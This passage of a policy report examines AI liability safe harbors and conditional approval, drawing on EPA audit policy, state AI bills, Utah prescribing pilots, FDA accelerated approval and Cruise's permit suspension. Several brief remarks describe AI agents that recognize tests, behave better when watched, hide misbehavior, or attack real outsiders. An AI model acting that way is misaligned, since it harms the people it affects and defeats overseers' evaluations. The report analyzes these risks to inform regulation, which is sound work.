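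Suppose an agent has committed 1,000 harmful acts in its first year of use, each causing $50,000 of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the problem, and a $3 million repair would end it. Without the test, victims can prove carelessness in one case in ten, so the developer pays $5 million for the past year and expects to pay another $5 million for the next. Testing and repairing the agent costs $4 million, but the test results would show that the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply all along. Last year's victims would then win every case and collect $50 million. The developer would therefore pay $54 million if it tested and repaired the agent, compared with $10 million if it did nothing, even though the repair would prevent $50 million of harm in the coming year.

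A safe harbor can change this. If the law bars last year's victims from using the report, the developer pays $4 million for the test and repair, plus the $5 million it would have owed those victims anyway. The total is $1 million less than it would pay if it didn't test. Last year's victims receive the same amount as they would have without the test, and the agent stops doing harm.

Protecting the report encourages testing only because the developer still risks liability if it does not test. If victims won fewer than 8% of their cases, the developer would save money by not testing, even with the report protected. The developer must also have to repair the agent to stop paying damages. If the law ended its liability in return for testing alone, the developer would pay for the $1 million test but not the $3 million repair.

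Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model disclosure rules in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* and find that forcing companies to disclose what they know about a product's risks can lead them to find out less, including when they are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference because a company pays for the harm whatever it knew.

Avoiding bad news can also become a habit across an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct compliance in Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Fear of lawsuits was not the main cause, so a safe harbor alone would probably not have solved the problem.

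### A safe harbor with a track record

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies for reporting their own violations. To qualify under its Audit Policy, revised in 2000, a company must find the violation through a systematic search that the law did not already require, disclose it within 21 days of discovery, and normally correct it within 60 days. The company must also act before an inspector or a claimant would have found the problem, take steps to prevent a repeat, and cooperate with the agency.

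A company that meets all nine conditions of the EPA's policy does not pay the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If it meets all of them except the requirement to search systematically for violations, that part falls by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Repeat offenders do not qualify, nor do violations that caused serious actual harm. The agency can judge good faith mostly from what the company did and when, so it does not need to know whether managers sincerely wanted to comply. Similar reasoning supports protecting companies that report incidents after releasing an AI system.

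The policy covers only government penalties, so a neighbor can still sue a company that poisoned their well. Other safe harbors limit private lawsuits. A 2021 Connecticut law bars punitive damages after a data breach if the company followed a recognized cybersecurity framework, and a 2018 Ohio law gives such a company a complete defense to some claims. Both protections are stronger than the presumption that Maryland's HB 712 would create for documented testing, because a claimant cannot overcome them by proving that the company was careless in some other way.

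Short and Toffel studied the EPA's policy in three papers. For *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they linked records of self-disclosed violations to individual facilities' enforcement histories. As in the example above, facilities were more likely to come forward if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar facilities that had not. Regulators later inspected the disclosers less, and the disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging, but a company that volunteers a disclosure may have already decided to improve, and matching facilities on past records cannot fully rule that out.

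*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and significantly less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor compared with those the EPA detected itself, and often concerned paperwork.

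An AI regulator could copy the EPA policy's deadlines and duty to repair, but the EPA could also send inspectors to a factory, and it had a settled definition of a violation. AI developers have no equally settled definition of a dangerous failure. The evidence is about fines, so it cannot show whether immunity from victims' claims would have a similar effect.

### Four safe harbors for AI

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, is a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers whose products licensed professionals use. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), concerns catastrophes. Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149* (Texas Legislature), contains defenses for companies that find their own violations. California's SB 813 began as a plan to give immunity to AI products that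 a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | Texas HB 149 | California SB 813, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from | Damages for errors in professional use | Damages for "critical harms" | State penalties | Damages for injury and property damage |
| Main condition | Published model card and specification | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Finding the violation through testing, feedback or review | Certificate from a private body |
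| Test result required | None | None | None | Whatever the certifier demands |
| Main exceptions | Recklessness, willful misconduct, harmful delay in updating | Intent or recklessness | Violations found in other ways | Intentional misconduct |
| Status | Not enacted | Stalled since May 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Enacted in September 2026 without immunity |

### The RISE Act

The RISE Act has the strictest publication rules of the four. Before release, the developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (hidden text the model receives before a user's question), any constitution used in training and the guidance for human raters. The developer may redact only trade secrets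 unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

The bill does not require any particular test or result. A model card reporting that an agent attacked outsiders in 60% of runs would meet the publication rules, just as one reporting 0% would. But a court might find that releasing the agent with the 60% rate was reckless, in which case the immunity would not apply.

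A safe harbor that excludes recklessness partly restores the incentive not to test. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that tested for a danger and found it is easier to call reckless than one that never tested. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which helps against a developer that suspected a particular danger and avoided confirming it but does little about one that stopped testing early.

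The duty to update has a similar weakness. A developer must revise its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". It loses immunity only if its delay causes harm after the deadline. At 1,000 harmful acts a year, the agent would commit about 82 in those 30 days. If the developer does not discover the failure, the 30 days do not start until it releases the next version.

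The bill's definition of "error" covers false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and also failure at a task that the product presents itself as able to do. If an agent does its task correctly but also does something harmful that nobody foresaw, that behavior may fit neither category, and the developer would have no immunity for what testing missed. The developer would often win a negligence case anyway, because courts rarely hold a company liable for failing to prevent what no reasonable company could foresee.

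Within its scope, the RISE Act moves much of the uncertainty to the professional. If an accountant uses an AI agent and it ruins a client's books, the client can still sue the accountant, who may have malpractice insurance. The accountant can check the agent's work but cannot retrain the model. An agent working without supervision may not qualify for the safe harbor, because the bill defines a learned professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using AI.

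The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Illinois SB 3444

Under SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm caused by its frontier model if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report summarizing its assessments. The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that occurs without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

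Cutinello, covering a committee hearing for the *Daily Line*, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI argued that the bill focused on the most serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. The company also warned against a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state policy called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026).

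The details support Anthropic's objection. The protocol need only include a "high-level summary" of testing procedures, and the developer may redact proprietary information as it thinks appropriate. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys itself, but the developer must follow it only "prior to the release". The developer could therefore neglect the promised monitoring and keep its immunity, unless a court found the neglect reckless.

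The bill also deems a developer with a similar protocol to comply if it agrees to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or if it gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, even if the agency does not find them safe. A developer that complies with another state's similar framework is also deemed to comply. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company might earn immunity in Illinois just by following California law. Illinois residents would then lose claims against the company without any gain in safety.

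Finally, a developer is exempt from the publication requirements if it does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A reasonable judgment can still miss a large difference, as Anthropic's did when it compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8.

The bill did not get out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists three deadline extensions before the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, which usually ends a bill's chances. Illinois instead enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers will need yearly audits by independent outside auditors from January 2028. Because the law requires these audits, the state did not have to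 offer immunity to get them.

### Texas's defenses

Texas comes closest to rewarding companies for looking for their own violations. According to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a law firm's summary, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. Following state agency guidelines or the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework can also support the defense. The statute applies the NIST provision only to violations that a company finds in an internal review, so following the framework does not provide general immunity.

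The state must also give the company a chance to cure a violation before suing, and it cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Developers can therefore test before release without creating evidence for a fine under this law.

The defense protects companies from very little, however. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) notes that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms. A company that intends a harm usually knows about it without red teaming, although in a large company one team may find what another did on purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and injured people keep whatever claims they have under ordinary liability law. The compliance vendor Glacis lists fines of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. Unlike the EPA's policy, the testing defense sets no deadline for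 reporting or correcting the problem.

### Certification by private bodies

The original version of California's SB 813 relied on private organizations to judge whether AI developers had been careful. The state's attorney general would have approved the organizations, which would then have certified models and applications. Anyone sued over injury or property damage would have had a complete defense if the product was certified at the time, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

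The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended the bill's approach as a way to reward early cooperation and give developers predictability, whereas a lawsuit comes only after someone is hurt. Besides publication, a certifier could require good test results and repairs, and could withdraw the certificate if a developer fell short.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. Under the bill, the attorney general could reject a certifier's plan but not modify it, and each certifier would audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

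The committee approved the bill 10–0, but by May 1, 2025, the defense had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill then stalled. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again in California and other states, with changes to the legal protection.

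GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. A state agency must set the criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Developers do not have to hire one, and those that do receive no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit met an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can decide how much weight to give the audit, and the claimant can argue that it tested for the wrong things.

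Developers worry that this provision will also work against them. BSA, a software trade association, objected that it could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation", so that a company without one would look careless. The law partly addresses this concern by ruling out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard. A jury may still ask why a rich company did not pay for an audit. That possibility may lead more developers to hire auditors than the original immunity would have, without disadvantaging victims.

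It is less clear how useful the audits will be. Industry groups told California lawmakers that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. They still have a reason to please clients, who might hire somebody else next year.

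*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire environmental auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. A state could assign and pay auditors of AI systems in the same way. Rechecking their results would be harder, because two honest teams may get different results from the same AI agent.

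Independent researchers whom nobody hired risk losing their accounts or being sued if their testing breaks a company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) therefore asks developers to promise not to punish research in good faith. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but private companies can still sue. The department's policy covers work designed to avoid harm to the public. In UK AISI's tests of July 2026, agents with open internet access attacked real outsiders, which shows that testers can fail to avoid such harm without bad intentions. Victims lose little when researchers are protected, because they can still sue the developer.

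### Standards and ordinary negligence

Developers already gain some legal protection from following a recognized standard. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework may carry weight in American negligence cases, because courts ask what reasonable practice requires. They cite a 1932 case in which Judge Learned Hand ruled that a tugboat owner was careless for not having a working radio receiver, though most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Hand later expressed the same reasoning as a formula.

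If that is right, a safe harbor mainly gives the developer certainty, but the claimant can no longer argue that the standard itself was too weak. The RISE Act would go further by comparing a model card's rigor with that of "industry peers". If every developer described its tests poorly, they would all meet that part of the definition, whereas in 1932 a judge could find a whole industry's practice inadequate.

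Ohio's cybersecurity law shows one way to keep a standard current. When victims of a data breach sue a company in tort for inadequate security, the company has a complete defense if it maintained and followed a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Nobody has good evidence of how well this works. The law took effect in November 2018, but few if any published court decisions have depended on the defense. It may keep some weak claims, and some good ones, from reaching a judge.

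A safe harbor law would be harder to design for AI than for cybersecurity, where an auditor can check whether a company encrypts its customer records. NIST's generative AI profile, first published in July 2024, lists about 200 suggested actions for managing risk, but it sets no limit on how often an agent may cause harm. It also appeared before agents could do a day of skilled work on their own. Texas law refers to the profile's most recent version, which helps only if NIST revises it quickly enough.

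### How closely somebody else looked

In American law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends on how thoroughly the government reviewed the device. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has twice decided whether this blocks lawsuits by injured patients.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The agency had cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market, through a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. The Court reasoned that the agency had compared the pacemaker with older products and had not approved its design as safe.

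In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that a patient could not sue over the design or labeling of a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the device had gone through full premarket approval. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this approval. Patients can still bring claims that a manufacturer broke the federal requirements. Full approval was rare. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way and cleared 3,148 through a lighter review.

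SB 3444 looks generous compared with these cases. A frontier developer in Illinois could gain immunity by publishing its own documents, whereas Medtronic got none in *Lohr* after twenty hours of government review. The bill's exemption for models that resemble earlier ones is a version of the "substantially equivalent" standard, except that the developer makes the comparison.

Even a fully approved product can be unsafe. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because they could fracture. Doctors had already implanted about 268,000. A federal court relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' claims in 2009. The patients then had to bargain after losing in court, and Medtronic settled for $268 million in 2010 while an appeal was pending.

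### Who bears the thousand harmful acts

Suppose the agent with 3,000 clean test tasks is about to enter use and will commit the 1,000 harmful acts a year that the test could not rule out. Under ordinary negligence, with victims winning one case in ten, the developer expects to pay $5 million a year and the victims bear the other $45 million. Because there are no past victims yet, the developer has a good reason to spend $4 million on the better test and the repair, which would prevent the harm.

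If publishing the 3,000 clean tasks gives the developer immunity, that reason disappears. The developer saves up to $5 million, and the victims bear all $50 million. They could sue the deployer, but it would cite the published test as evidence that it chose the agent carefully. If the agent recognized nine tests in ten, the harm could reach $500 million a year, and the developer would still be immune.

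None of the four texts would produce this result automatically. The RISE Act would apply only if licensed professionals used the agent for clients. Texas's defense affects only state penalties. Under the first version of SB 813, victims would bear the whole loss if a certifier had accepted the 3,000 tasks as enough. SB 3444 would not apply, because $50 million is far below its threshold. Under that Illinois bill, a developer would have remained liable for $900 million of property damage but could have escaped liability for $1.1 billion. A cap would address developers' legitimate concern about unlimited liability without eliminating liability when the damage is greatest.

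A legislature could also protect developers only from punitive damages, as Connecticut does after data breaches. Victims who prove carelessness would still receive compensation, and developers would have less to fear from their own test reports. They would still have some incentive to avoid testing, because a report could help victims win ordinary damages.

The Trump administration has rejected a broad liability shield. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs were warning of a possible catastrophe while asking the government to relieve them of liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His position makes federal immunity for catastrophes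 less likely, but Congress and the states write most of the relevant law, and he was not addressing a narrow bill like the RISE Act.

In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues against any special legal regime that would free AI companies from ordinary liability. Investors avoid products that carry large liabilities, so the prospect of lawsuits can stop a dangerous product before anybody builds it. Teachout adds that lawsuits against drugmakers exposed risks that regulators had missed. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm and prove fault, which AI often makes difficult. This is a reason to make developers produce more evidence about their systems, but a safe harbor that requires only publication does little to improve that evidence.

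A better condition would require the developer to show that its tests could have caught the problem. Testers could train copies of the agent to misbehave in known ways, mix them with normal copies, and count how many the test detects. If it caught 19 of 20, a clean result for the real agent would be some evidence of good behavior, but a developer whose test caught only two would not qualify. Even a good score would apply only to the kinds of misbehavior the testers planted, and an agent that learned to hide its behavior during training might hide it better than the copies do.

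## Provisional and conditional approval

A regulator who cannot tell whether an agent is safe enough can grant conditional approval instead of making a final decision. This approval lets the agent operate within limits and requires further evidence. It can expire, and the regulator can withdraw it.

Most schemes follow the same sequence. The developer first meets an entry requirement, such as passing a set of tests. The regulator then permits the system on a small scale, or only for certain users or tasks, and sets a date by which the developer must supply more evidence. After reviewing that evidence, the regulator widens the permission, renews it or withdraws it.

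Suppose a regulator thinks the agent in the running example is equally likely to do harm once in 10,000 tasks or once in 1,000. If each task brings a benefit of $20 and each harmful act costs $50,000, a year of a million tasks would bring a net gain of $15 million at the lower rate and a net loss of $30 million at the higher one. The average is a loss of $7.5 million, so a regulator who can only approve or refuse should refuse.

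Suppose the regulator can allow a trial of 50,000 tasks. The safer agent would commit about 5 harmful acts in the trial and the more dangerous one about 50, so the regulator could almost certainly tell them apart, provided somebody notices the harm. The trial loses $375,000 on average, but half the time it reveals the safer agent, which then gains $15 million in its first full year. On average, the trial and the year after it gain about $7.1 million, compared with nothing if the regulator refuses approval.

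That gain depends on the regulator withdrawing the dangerous agent. If the agent stays in use, it causes a net loss of $30 million over the following year. The trial is better than refusal only if the regulator would withdraw a dangerous agent at least 52.5% of the time.

Trials also produce better evidence than tests, because the agent is doing real work. Still, an agent might behave better while somebody checks everything it does, and its good behavior may not continue once checks are rare.

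Conditional approval fails when the harm is irreversible. A trial of 50,000 tasks is very unlikely to reveal a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks, and withdrawing the agent afterward would not undo the harm. Conditional approval also fails once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and remove its safeguards. A developer can keep the decision reversible by offering the model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later, if at all.

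### Utah's pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two 12-month extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. To take part, a company must give the office a demonstration version to attack, its insurance policy, and any test cases from its own red-teaming of generative AI, as described in the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

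In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages.

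| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | None |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. The state also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

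By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error exclude only error rates above about 3%, and 500 exclude only rates above about 0.6%. A system that makes a serious error once in 500 patients has a 37% chance of making none in its first 500. If it then treated 5,000 people, it would make about ten serious errors. Each would have a one in ten chance of being in the physicians' sample, so the sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The review of every reported side effect would catch a bad rash, but probably not a skin cancer that the system had mistaken for a pimple.

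The 95% agreement requirement is better at detecting a generally mediocre system. If physicians would agree with only 90% of a system's decisions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching agreement on 95 out of 100. But a disagreement over the strength of a cream counts the same as one over a dangerous prescription, so the separate condition about serious events matters.

These odds are tolerable for acne creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test products whose mistakes could do serious or lasting damage. Patients also keep their right to sue, and the office's signed contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. But Utah cannot waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system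 might be a medical device that needs federal review.

An earlier pilot shows how hard it is to decide how many prescriptions physicians should review. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its list covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under the original agreement, physicians could stop approving each renewal in advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. If physicians found no errors in those 250, the rule of three would exclude error rates above 1.2% in that group with 95% confidence. The state also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a barbiturate, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The reviewers who vetted the pilot had accepted the original terms, but conditional approval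 let the state correct them after the pilot had started.

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state declined the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce reasoned that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer was fair for the first phase, but it will not apply later, when more patients rely on the service and physicians review only a sample of refills.

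About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. A 95% requirement, like Nolla's, falls between those figures, so whether a system passes can depend on how its regulatory agreement defines a disagreement.

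### Medicines approved on early evidence

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a form of conditional approval, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious illnesses. It grants this approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

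Many confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval ran late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had passed their original deadline, one by nearly 12 years. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales, and patients hesitate to join a trial that may give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

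In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff followed 46 conditional approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 cases. Some conversions therefore rested on another early sign, such as slower tumor growth, and it was still uncertain whether those drugs helped patients live longer or better when their approval stopped being conditional.

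Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The first change probably matters most, because patients have less reason to enroll in a trial once they can get the drug by prescription.

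The European Union reverses the default with its conditional marketing authorization, available since 2006, which lasts one year and ends unless the European Commission renews it. In principle, this puts the burden on the company instead of the regulator, but renewal became routine. The authorities revoked none of the 30 conditional authorizations granted in the first ten years. Of these, 11 became standard authorizations, 17 remained conditional, and companies withdrew 2 for commercial reasons.

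Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorization in the EU in 2014. In September 2023, the EU's expert committee recommended against renewal after a further trial failed to confirm the benefit. Families of boys with the disease campaigned to keep the drug, and the Commission asked the committee to look at the evidence again. The authorization ended only in March 2025, and individual countries could still allow use of the drug.

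### Change plans for AI medical devices

An approval normally covers the product the regulator examined, but developers often update AI systems. In a 2022 law, Congress confirmed that the FDA may approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the effects on risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then release a version that stays within the plan without asking the FDA again. For example, it might retrain its scan-reading program on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version only if accuracy does not fall.

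Testing a series of updates increases the chance that a bad version will pass. Suppose a plan requires 300 test cases without a serious error. A version that makes such an error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. A plan should therefore limit how many versions a manufacturer may try, or require new and larger tests for each.

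There is little public evidence on how devices have performed after such changes. The approach also suits a single-task program better than a general-purpose model, whose developer often cannot list in advance what an update will change. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model as of April 2026.

### Driverless cars in California

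California issues permits for driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles licenses testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, and then commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected that the cars got in the way of its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

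On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The agency also said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

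The suspension took 22 days, far less time than it took to remove Makena or Translarna. The DMV could act on its own authority without a long hearing, and it had clear evidence of an injury. The decision was also easier because Cruise had only a few hundred cars and San Franciscans had plenty of other ways to get around. Regulators would find it harder to stop a service the size of Waymo's, which by the spring of 2025 was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities.

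### Why permission is hard to withdraw

As people arrange their lives or businesses around a product, the cost of stopping rises. Suppose the agent in the running example turns out to be the dangerous one, with a net loss of $30 million a year. By then its deployers have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and replacing the agent would cost them $40 million. A regulator who looks only one year ahead will let the agent continue, though the same regulator would never have approved it. Over two years, withdrawal is clearly right, since it avoids $60 million of losses. But the $40 million falls on companies that can organize and complain, while the people who would bear the losses may not yet know that they will be victims.

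Limits on scale contain the harm during a trial and keep it practical for the regulator to refuse approval afterward. If the agent handles only 5% of the work, for example, replacing it might cost only $2 million. A regulator could also require deployers to keep a working substitute. Utah's pilots do this to some extent by requiring each company to have licensed physicians who can take over a case.

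Long permits can make a product harder to withdraw, because deployers come to depend on it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. After ten years, few deployers would remember how to work without the product.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the EU

The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for any damage to others. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use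 as evidence of compliance.

Every member state originally had to have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved that deadline to August 2, 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Until those duties apply, companies don't risk fines for breaking them, so they have less reason to enter a sandbox.

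Companies can also test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. They generally need the participants' informed consent and a test plan that the authority has approved. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out.

The act allows such a test only if people can effectively reverse or disregard what the system decides. An employer testing hiring software could satisfy this by having a person reconsider the rejected candidates before filling the job. An agent that sends payments or deletes files would need a delay or a backup. The power to reverse each decision protects people better than a power to withdraw the system after the harm is done.

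### Review of frontier models before release

In the United States, the dispute is over whether the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates major developers' models before release, under voluntary agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes as focused on national security risks.

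President Trump built on this with an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, which gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to be covered, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

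The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to the text quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. PBS reported that Trump canceled a signing event in May because he feared an earlier version would endanger the American lead over China. That version had a 90-day review window, according to a former White House lawyer quoted in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order gives officials more information about a model, but if they find a danger, they can only ask the developer to wait.

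Several proposals would go further.

| Proposal | Review | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
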